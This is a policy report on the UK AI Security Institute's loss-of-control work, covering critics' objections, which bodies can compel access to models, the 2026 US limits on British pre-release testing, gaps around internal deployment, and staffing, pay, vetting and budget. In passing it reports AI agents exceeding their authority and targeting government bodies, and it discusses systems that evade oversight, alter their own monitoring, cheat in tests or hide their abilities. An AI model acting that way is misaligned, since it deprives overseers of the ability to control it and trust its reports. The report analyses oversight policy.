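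Another argument is that the work must happen inside government because it needs classified knowledge. Kyle stressed the institute's links with defence scientists, the National Cyber Security Centre and the rest of the national security community. This argument is stronger for weapons and cyber work than for loss-of-control work. AISI publishes many of its questions about control and alignment and pays outsiders to work on them. Loss-of-control staff more often need companies' secrets, such as what an unreleased agent has permission to do.

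### What the critics object to

Some critics doubt the risk itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts that AI is already causing harm and that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he objects that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligent system with a motive to harm people would manage to kill everyone. He is right that this step often gets little attention, but his objection concerns human extinction, and much loss-of-control work is about agents that could do serious damage well short of that.

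Others worry more about the harms that get neglected. After the renaming, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias out of AISI's scope. He pointed to past scandals over biased systems in countries including Australia and the Netherlands, according to LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a fuller version of his statement, published in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he called national security "an essential duty of any government" and welcomed fast action on crime, but objected that he could see no plan for the other harms if AISI was not going to address them.

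The government replied that its fairness and assurance programmes covered them. Later evidence has cast doubt on this. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* credited the government with important steps on national security but found that no single body co-ordinated AI regulation, which left some people with no redress when AI harmed them. The committee had heard about systems that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Narayan had told the committee in February that he had not seen any review of the gaps in the law on AI.

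Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that a lack of resources was the greatest hurdle, Computer Weekly reported. Her commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said was equivalent to a 35% cut. The regulators thought they largely had the legal powers they needed against discrimination but could not afford to use them proactively. The committee disagreed about the law, which it called "patchy and confused", and asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

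Another objection is that governments have let AI companies decide which risks are important. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has "been permitted to set the terms of debate" and has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. AlgorithmWatch made a similar case about the 2023 Bletchley summit in *AI Safety Summit*. It accepted that governments should pay attention to speculative security risks, but wanted them to act as a counterweight to interests that already had wealth and power.

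The press release announcing the new name gave these critics some support, because it also announced a partnership between the government and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive said he looked forward to exploring how its assistant, Claude, could help government agencies. Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, argued that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She was writing about military uses of AI, but her point applies at least as strongly to loss of control, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

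One objection is that the companies exaggerate the danger for profit. Marcus thinks a decade of alarm has made them richer, but he also sees good reason to believe that some of them are sincere. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* summarises an MIT Technology Review analysis, which notes that warning people about a catastrophe caused by your own product is not an obvious way to sell it. The companies' motives matter less if a public body can run its own tests and publish results they dislike. AISI can do some of this, but it depends on companies granting access voluntarily, so the objection still has some force.

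The institute's choice of staff can also limit which risks it notices. The Edinburgh Futures Institute published criticism of AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, for seeking its knowledge from technical experts. A team of technical experts could easily miss passive loss of control.

Some critics want less work on risk of any kind. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. But the government already had an action plan for encouraging AI adoption, and only one institute that tested frontier models for serious risks.

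### Whether the two compete

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes British legislators as caught between "preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm". Loss of control has not taken up most of the government's legislative effort, as it should have if it were crowding out present harms. By February 2026 ministers had sought powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law and moved to clarify the criminal liability of developers whose models can create child sexual abuse material. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but in autumn 2026 Narayan still said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

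Ministers' attention has also shifted between present and future harms. In February 2026 Narayan welcomed what he saw as an international shift away from abstract, long-term questions and towards child safety and violence against women and girls. By 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was making control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. According to Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and AISI's letter about loss of control together got Burnham "truly exercised". The attack, a harm that had already occurred, seems to have made him more receptive to the warning about future loss of control.

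Incident reporting is the best example of practical work that serves both loss-of-control efforts and efforts to address existing harms. According to the House of Lords Library, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants reporting duties for developers as part of a broad law on AI harms, while RAND has suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting for loss of control. A single form could record what the system did, who set it to work, whom it harmed and how it was stopped. The UK's planned 24-hour reporting rule for serious cyberattacks on essential services would cover only some of these cases, and would miss, for instance, a benefits system that wrongly refused thousands of claims.

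Oversight of agents in public services is another shared interest. Suppose a department uses an agent to check benefit claims. A discrimination specialist would ask whether it wrongly refuses some groups more than others, and a loss-of-control specialist would ask whether staff could notice its mistakes and overrule it. Both need a record of each decision and an official with enough time and authority to reverse it. The human rights committee complained that people often cannot tell why an AI system produced a result, and this opacity is also a cause of passive loss of control.

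No UK body is clearly responsible for this problem. Narayan told the committee that each department was responsible for its own ethics and that the Government Digital Service shared standards between them, but he could not say what powers it had to enforce those standards. AISI could help by testing whether officials catch an agent's mistakes, without deciding what counts as discrimination.

The government does have to decide how to divide its funding. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that a bill on frontier AI safety is justified only alongside more funding for existing regulators and a plan to close known gaps in the law. That condition is sensible, but cutting AISI's loss-of-control team would not meet it. The savings would reach the EHRC only if ministers chose to send them there, and an engineer who tests whether models hide their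 abilities can't easily replace an equality lawyer.

Inside AISI, loss-of-control work competes mainly with misuse work. Both need the same kind of engineers, the same computing power and the same few days with a model before its release. When leaders have one post to fill, they should ask who would do the work if AISI didn't, and what the country would lose by waiting a year. The first question often favours loss of control, because the police and other agencies already work on crime. The second may favour misuse if criminals are about to gain a new capability. It would also make sense to guarantee loss of control a minimum number of staff, since requests about crime will nearly always be more urgent.

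### What the 2026 incidents changed

Reports that AI companies' agents had acted unpredictably and targeted government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada made it harder to describe loss of control as a risk that existed only in forecasts and staged experiments, as a critic could fairly have done before 2026. Breese lists these reports among the reasons for growing pressure to legislate. An agency that has to investigate an intrusion and repair its systems has already been harmed, even if nobody intended it.

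These incidents are still far from the worst scenarios, in which a system keeps operating while capable people try to shut it down. Business Today reports that today's systems are far from having the capabilities an extinction-level event would require. One MIT Technology Review contributor it cites sees no realistic way for present-day AI to kill everyone, while another is more cautious about ruling it out.

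Staff who investigate agents that exceed their authority can now justify their posts with actual incidents, but the case for funding research on systems that nobody could stop still rests on forecasts.

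## Choosing the host body and securing access to models

A loss-of-control team's place in government largely determines how it gets access to the models it tests. A regulator can demand access, but a research institute or standards agency has to ask, and the developer or the developer's government may refuse. The UK's institute is the best known, but it has relied on voluntary access, and in September 2026 its access to the newest American models came into doubt.

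### What each host can compel

| Body | Host | What it can compel | Loss of control in its public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, previously the science department | Nothing | Named, with its own teams |
| US CAISI | NIST, a standards agency | Nothing | Implied, through work on the security of agents |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Documents, access for testing, restriction or recall of a model, fines | Named, in the code of practice |
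| South Korea's institute | A national electronics laboratory | Nothing | Named in the launch announcement |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Nothing | Implied, through funding for alignment research |
| Singapore's institute | A university research centre | Nothing | Implied, through the Singapore Consensus |
| Japan's institute | A government IT agency | Nothing | Absent from its 2024 evaluation guide |
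| Australia's institute | Industry department | Nothing | Unclear: its agreement with AISI covers evaluation practice and shared findings |

When the UK government founded its institute in 2023, it argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard. That argument and the need for classified knowledge are reasons to do the work inside government, but neither requires the power to compel anyone.

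US CAISI belongs to an agency that develops measurements and standards and does not regulate AI companies. When the Commerce Department gave the center its new remit in June 2025, it told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. The center addressed loss of control indirectly in January 2026, when it asked for comments on the security of AI agents and included agents that pursue misaligned objectives with no attacker involved. A standards agency is a good place for measurement work because companies are used to working with it on technical questions, but it gives much less protection to a subject that the government in office would rather not discuss.

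The research-led institutes are in a similar position, and most of them are smaller. South Korea was the most explicit about the subject. Its science ministry's launch announcement in November 2024 listed loss of control over AI alongside technical limitations and human misuse. Canada's institute helps pay for the Alignment Project, the research fund that AISI leads. Japan's 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety covers ten topics, from toxic output to data quality, but not loss of control.

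These bodies can partly make up for their lack of power by pooling what they learn. According to Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary debate *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) has co-ordinated a ten-member international network on AI measurement and evaluation since December 2025. Its members include the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya. In May 2026, AISI also announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work on evaluation methods and share research findings. A country without its own access to models can use shared findings, but it can't choose what the testers investigate, and the arrangement fails if the one member with access loses it.

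### The European Union's legal powers

The European Commission is the only host in the table that can order a developer to open a model for testing. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act (2024). The Act puts its heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties in stages:

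1. It can require documents and information from the company that provides the model.
2. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code.
3. It can ask the provider to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
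4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules or refuses access, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must always assess four systemic risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control therefore has an official place in EU supervision that does not depend on ministerial statements.

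In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, and one of the six lots was for loss of control. This is a sensible way for a regulator to start, because a power to inspect is of little use without people who know what to look for. One risk is that the expertise stays with the contractors.

The Act mostly applies only once a company places a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company that sells a model only to American customers, or uses it only in its own offices, could argue that the Commission has no right to see it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a similar case, in which Anthropic kept its new Mythos 5.1 model inside the United States and gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5. This did not test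 the Commission's powers under the Act, because ENISA does not hold them, but European officials still had to work on the previous version.

### Who is responsible in the UK

AISI no longer belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from July 2026, announced that Andy Burnham's new government would divide the department's functions among other departments and move AISI to the Cabinet Office, which co-ordinates policy for the Prime Minister. AI strategy moved with it, and a new AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser, would sit in the same part of government.

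The move brings AISI closer to the people who could act on a warning. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. After AISI wrote to Burnham in November, he also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, 10 Downing Street announced.

Hosting AISI in the Cabinet Office has a drawback, because the Cabinet Office now also leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. If AISI found that officials had stopped checking the AI systems they use, it would be criticising its own host's programme. AISI's previous department also promoted AI, but the conflict is now more direct. A right to publish findings without the host's approval would help.

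Several other bodies have a part in loss-of-control work:

- **The Central AI Risk Function** co-ordinates efforts across government to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control. The science department set it up in autumn 2023 to work with AISI, the House of Lords Library explains. The July fact sheet does not mention it, which leaves its position after the break-up uncertain.
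- **The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)** protects British networks. In October 2026 ministers asked it to plan for incidents involving agents, together with AISI and the culture department, which now also covers digital policy.
- **MI5** named the risk in its October 2025 threat update. Sir Ken McCallum spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", and said that people should expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about it already.

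Under this arrangement, AISI handles the science, the risk function co-ordinates, the NCSC defends networks, and MI5 assesses threats to national security. The division is reasonable, but the bodies may not mean the same thing by loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked how the science department defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI's research and funding but gave no definition. Without a shared definition, if an agent broke into a hospital network, the NCSC could treat it as a cyber incident, AISI as a control failure and MI5 as a possible hostile act, with each waiting for another to take the lead. The Cabinet Office is well placed to settle this because it routinely agrees terms and names leads across departments.

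Parliament must also be able to question the institute. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when AISI offered a date on which MPs would be away. Slow replies are common in Whitehall, but AISI's results depend on private agreements with companies, so outsiders have few other ways to find out how well the arrangement works.

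### How UK access became uncertain in 2026

AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its launch (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The agreements seemed to be working very well in the spring of 2026. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026), and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) cites this access as evidence of how far others trusted the institute.

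But trust between AISI and a company does not bind the company's government. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company cut off every customer to avoid breaking it. Lutnick's department could shut off a model worldwide within days of its launch, although US CAISI, the center it houses, could not compel anyone.

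Four days later a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement was reassuring only about past access. The American government later partly lifted the restrictions, but Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* treats the episode as a sign of how quickly foreign decisions can change what Britain can use.

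Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. TNW, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a related fear, that Washington would become the only place to review frontier models. The Trump administration had not published its framework for AI security, so British officials had no published account of American testing to rely on.

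De Zoete confirmed the gap in a letter to Liam Byrne, the committee chair. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as writing that Anthropic had made clear "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and spoke to industry partners daily. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another line, that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", which does not claim access to every model. The letter established that Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but the published extracts do not explain why the company limited access to US organisations.

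Later in September, Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An unnamed American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to Mythos in the spring, unless the US government had finished its own review first or made an exception.

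Politico described Washington's action as a request for a delay, not a permanent ban. Even a delay matters for loss-of-control work, because a team that tracks whether each generation of models is more prone to evade oversight needs comparable results from each one while the developer can still change the model easily.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account of the story, which included no immediate comment from the White House or either company. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) described this as a resumption of testing.

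The one model he named comes from Google, but the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express noted that the announcement did not list all the models under test, and that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. It was therefore unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or the models that prompted the request, and whether American officials would still get access first. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but his remark that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" is probably more useful for planning.

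An institute in this position should write down, for each developer, what triggers access, how many working days testers get and what happens if another government objects. It should also maintain a testing programme that needs nobody's permission, using open-weight models and the commercial versions of closed ones. Testers can learn a good deal about a model's behaviour this way, but they would lack what developers usually reserve for trusted partners, such as versions without safeguards and information about how the company uses the model internally.

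### Why internal deployment is a larger gap for loss of control

Voluntary access usually begins when a company is preparing a release, which is late for loss-of-control work because the model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

Suppose a company uses an unreleased agent for five months to write and run training software, then gives AISI a copy for two weeks before launch. The testers can find out what the copy can do and how it behaves in a staged setting, but not whether the agent was allowed to change its own monitoring in the second month or whether anyone read the alerts. For that they would need records of the agent's permissions, its activity logs and an interview with the engineers. If the company never released the agent, an access arrangement based on releases would not cover it.

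Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agents in several of the 2026 incidents were being tested at the time, so the problem is already a practical one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, lists insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment as one of ten gaps in the UK's framework.

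Theft or misuse by insiders can also happen before release, but the remedies are familiar, such as vetting, access controls and secure storage, and the company has an obvious reason to protect its property. It has less reason to slow down an agent that saves its engineers time, particularly if the only evidence of a problem is a few odd log entries.

The gap also affects the choice of host. The Commission has the strongest powers in the table, but the AI Act's exemption for development work leaves it least able to use them during development, the period that matters most for active loss of control. A voluntary institute could in principle get more access than a regulator if a company invited it in. AISI's control work already depends on such invitations, but the companies with the poorest controls have the least reason to offer them.

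### Whether to give the work legal powers

British ministers have discussed both putting AISI on a statutory footing and creating a legal power to make companies hand over models. A statutory footing would write AISI's existence and purpose into law, making it harder for a later minister to abolish the institute or narrow its remit. According to the House of Lords Library, the government said in January 2025 that it intended to do this. A statutory footing would not by itself oblige any company to hand over a model.

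The government long resisted such a power. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to the UK Parliament record. This makes sense for a tool that sorts job applications, but a frontier model inside a laboratory has no point of use that a British regulator supervises.

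In the same month, researchers proposed ways to fill that gap. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) called for a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted compulsory testing before deployment and powers for regulators to intervene when a model posed serious risks.

UK ministers took limited steps in autumn 2026. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed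 rules and a consultation to follow.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. On her reading, the law could cover a developer if, for example, a British energy company or data centre used its model. She objected that the government had introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine them.

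If she has described the powers correctly, they are broad enough that her complaint about scrutiny is fair. But the clause may be too narrow for loss-of-control work. If the law covers a developer because an essential service uses its model, it could leave out a model that only the developer uses.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most complete proposal on 18 November. It pointed out that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the remedy, which is an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could:

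- require independent checks of a company's safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit deployment
- suspend services whose risks nobody can control

Ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The committee wants the safeguards to apply during development, when they would do most to reduce the risk of loss of control.

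Companies may be open with a body that cannot punish them, and keeping the regulator separate from AISI would help to preserve that openness. Some of it would still be lost, because the regulator would act on AISI's evidence. Parliament would have to decide which findings AISI must pass on to the regulator. A reasonable rule would keep routine test results confidential but require AISI to report a serious danger that the company had refused to fix.

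The UK's limited reach is harder to deal with. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, and the committee itself describes them as beyond British jurisdiction. A company that disliked an order could keep its model out of the UK. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that Britain has neither the US government's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's market power. It does have some leverage over companies with British staff, customers or data centres, including Google DeepMind, which is based in London. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has suggested making cloud providers liable for AI systems that escape control and run on their machines. Such liability could apply to machines in the UK regardless of who built the model.

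No British law could have settled the September dispute on its own. If the British government ordered an American company to share a model and the US government forbade it, the company would almost certainly obey the US government. Legal powers are useful when a company is reluctant to share, but persuading a reluctant ally takes diplomacy and something to offer in return. Cavanaugh and Singer think Britain's specialised AI industry could provide some of that leverage, alongside AISI's expertise.

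Smith also argues that regulation delays British access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The figures are a reason to draft a frontier AI law carefully, but they do not show how such a law would affect access. The UK had no such law, so something else must have caused its 7%, and the EU has many digital rules besides the AI Act that could explain its higher figure.

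Companies also have a legitimate security concern, because every outside tester with deep access to a model is another route by which a hostile state could steal it. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes Louise Marie Hurel, a RUSI researcher, describing these risks as "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised". A government that wants a right of access should first be able to show that its own testers can keep a model secure. Inspecting systems on the developer's premises would avoid moving the weights, and it would suit questions about internal deployment because the permissions and logs are already there.

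Of the powers on offer, a right to information about internal deployment would do the most for loss-of-control work with the least burden on developers. It could require a developer with a British presence to tell AISI when it gives an unreleased agent access to its training code or security systems, what limits apply and who monitors them. It would not block any release or require the company to send its weights anywhere. A power to halt training would matter more in an emergency, but ministers could not use it sensibly without knowing what was running.

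## Staff, skills and budget

An institute can't make much use of information about a developer's unreleased agents unless its staff can interpret it. Few people can, and the developers want to hire them too.

### Whom AISI hires

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its early-2026 advertisement for the agent risk-modelling team to everyone from junior researchers to principal scientists. It gave examples of the experience it wanted:

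- producing threat models, risk analyses or safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), in AI or another field
- publishing research or substantial analysis on complex and uncertain subjects
- explaining technical arguments in writing to specialists and non-specialists
- knowing either cybersecurity or AI alignment research in depth

Few people know both cybersecurity and alignment well, so it makes sense to hire people who know either one. A cybersecurity specialist can work out how an agent might get from a company's test network to the open internet, while an alignment researcher can better judge whether it would try. Writing skill also matters, because officials base decisions on the risk models these staff write, and red teams turn them into tests.

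The other technical teams at the AI Security Institute (AISI) recruit for different skills. For its Misuse Red Team, AISI wanted people who had done hands-on research with large language models (the technology behind chatbots), had published in leading machine-learning journals or conferences, and wrote clean research code. Its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team looks for cybersecurity experts and software engineers. In its August 2026 advertisement *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, AISI asked for a PhD or equivalent experience in virology, microbiology or a related field.

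| Role | Main expertise | Machine-learning research experience | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk modeller for agents | Structured risk analysis, with cybersecurity or alignment | A bonus | Eligibility preferred, highest level possible |
| Virologist | Virology or microbiology, and biosecurity risk | Not needed, but must be able to discuss AI tests with researchers | Compulsory, including the highest level |
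| Cyber and autonomy tester | Cybersecurity or software engineering | Not specified | Eligibility for a basic check preferred, more for some roles |
| Misuse red-teamer | Attacks on language models and their safeguards | Central | Eligibility for a basic check preferred, more for some roles |

The rule is stricter for the virologist probably because a detailed finding about how a model helps someone work with a dangerous virus could itself help an attacker. Loss-of-control staff need clearance mainly when they use intelligence material or work with security agencies.

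Cybersecurity is the easiest skill to share between misuse and loss-of-control work. AISI's cyber and autonomy team already tests hacking, autonomy and the ability to do AI research, and it investigates models that cheat in tests. An AISI job description, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, calls cyber capabilities a common bottleneck in scenarios involving autonomous systems as well as chemical and biological harm. For example, an agent would have to get past a company's network defences to copy itself out.

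Work on passive loss of control calls for different experience. AISI accepts experience in risk analysis from other fields, so a hospital or railway safety engineer could apply to its risk-modelling team. That engineer would probably know more than most alignment researchers about how staff stop checking a machine. An institute that wants such people should name their professions in its job advertisements, since they are unlikely to search for AI alignment jobs.

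The AI Security Institute (AISI) also seems to expect to need skills it does not yet have. In August 2026 it invited researchers to get in touch if their skills fitted none of its current workstreams but they had ideas for controlling and investigating AI systems that are more than a year away.

### Pay

AISI's technical staff earn between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Their pay combines a civil service base salary with a "technical talent allowance", which lets AISI pay specialists far more than their civil service grade would normally permit. In early 2026 the allowance made up £76,230 of the £145,000 package at the top level, or about 53%.

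That share has since fallen because AISI raised base pay without raising the total:

| Top-level package | Base salary | Allowance | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | £68,770 | £76,230 | 53% |
| September 2026 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 49% |
| Late November 2026 | £76,475 | £68,525 | 47% |

Someone at the top level was therefore paid no more in November than in March. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page puts the employer's pension contribution at 28.97% of base salary, so the higher base raised the contribution from about £19,900 to £22,200 a year. But a researcher comparing job offers will probably look at the £145,000 first.

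Developers can usually pay more than a government body, and they can offer shares, which it cannot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic has advertised for alignment researchers in London, where AISI is based. The listed subjects included AI control, on which AISI has its own team.

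AISI can't match the pay at AI companies, but it offers staff early access to models from several developers, freedom from commercial pressure and direct influence on government. The dispute over access to American models is therefore a staffing problem as well as a testing problem, because a researcher who accepted lower pay to study unreleased models has less reason to stay if AISI loses access to them.

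Higher pay for a small group would also be affordable. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Paying 100 people the top package would cost £14.5 million, about 22% of that budget. An extra £50,000 each for 20 loss-of-control specialists would cost £1 million, or about 1.5%. Fairness is a harder objection than cost, because an official on the same grade without an allowance already earns little more than half as much.

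### Security clearance

The two clearances that matter most for this work are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). According to the government guide *National security vetting* (2024), SC allows regular access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET material. For SC, vetting staff check criminal records, credit history and MI5 records. People need DV for frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material. It adds a full review of the person's finances, a detailed interview and enquiries with referees.

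AISI has published conflicting figures for how long applicants need to have lived in the UK:

| AISI source | SC | DV |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-modelling advertisement, early 2026 | 2 years | Around 5 years |
| Virologist advertisement, August 2026 | 5 years | Around 10 years |
| Careers page, late November 2026 | 2 years or more | 10 years or more |

Applicants should plan on ten years of residence for DV. Both later sources give that figure, and only the early advertisement gives five, which is probably an error or an outdated rule. Someone who moved to London in January 2021 would have met the five-year condition by March 2026 but would not meet the ten-year one until 2031. The SC figures still conflict, so anyone with two to five years of residence should ask before applying. AISI describes all these periods as typical, which suggests that exceptions are possible.

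The institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles. An alignment researcher from abroad could therefore start work fairly soon but might not qualify for the most secret material for a decade. This is especially difficult for the risk-modelling team, because AISI wants it to draw on expertise from the national security community. One solution is for uncleared staff to develop methods on public models and for cleared colleagues to apply them to secret information, but the cleared staff must then be good enough researchers to do this without help.

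A manager also can't count on a start date. The government's vetting agency, UKSV, tells applicants in *United Kingdom Security Vetting* that its helpdesk cannot give exact timescales. An institute should begin vetting people as soon as they accept an offer and give them useful work that doesn't require clearance in the meantime.

### Size, leadership and budget

In June 2026, AISI listed Adam Beaumont as interim director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Chris Summerfield as research director. By the end of November, at least three of the four had left those posts. De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as AISI's directors, and the careers page listed Irving as a former chief scientist. Irving had been the named adviser to the risk-modelling team when it was recruiting in March.

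Leung's move affected more than AISI because she was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads the taskforce. The government promised to appoint another prime ministerial adviser "in due course".

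AISI had an unusually direct route to the Prime Minister because one person held both jobs, but the arrangement depended heavily on her. The route survived her departure, since Burnham acted on the directors' letter two months later. A formal right for the institute's director to brief the Prime Minister would make the route less dependent on who holds which post.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, cites both AISI's annual budget of about £66 million and £240 million that the government gave it in 2025. The larger sum would cover about three and a half years at the annual rate, so it is probably a multi-year settlement that includes the annual budgets. If so, adding the two would count the same money twice.

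In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government gave AISI an additional £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money will pay for testing, research and technical standards, and lists no separate sum for loss of control. The money would add £40 million a year to the June budget (about 60%) if it covers three years, or £24 million a year (about 36%) if it covers five.

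The £500 million that 10 Downing Street later attributed to the Budget is a much broader figure. It includes cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of frontier AI. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) breaks down a package of £415 million for AI security:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
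| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million |

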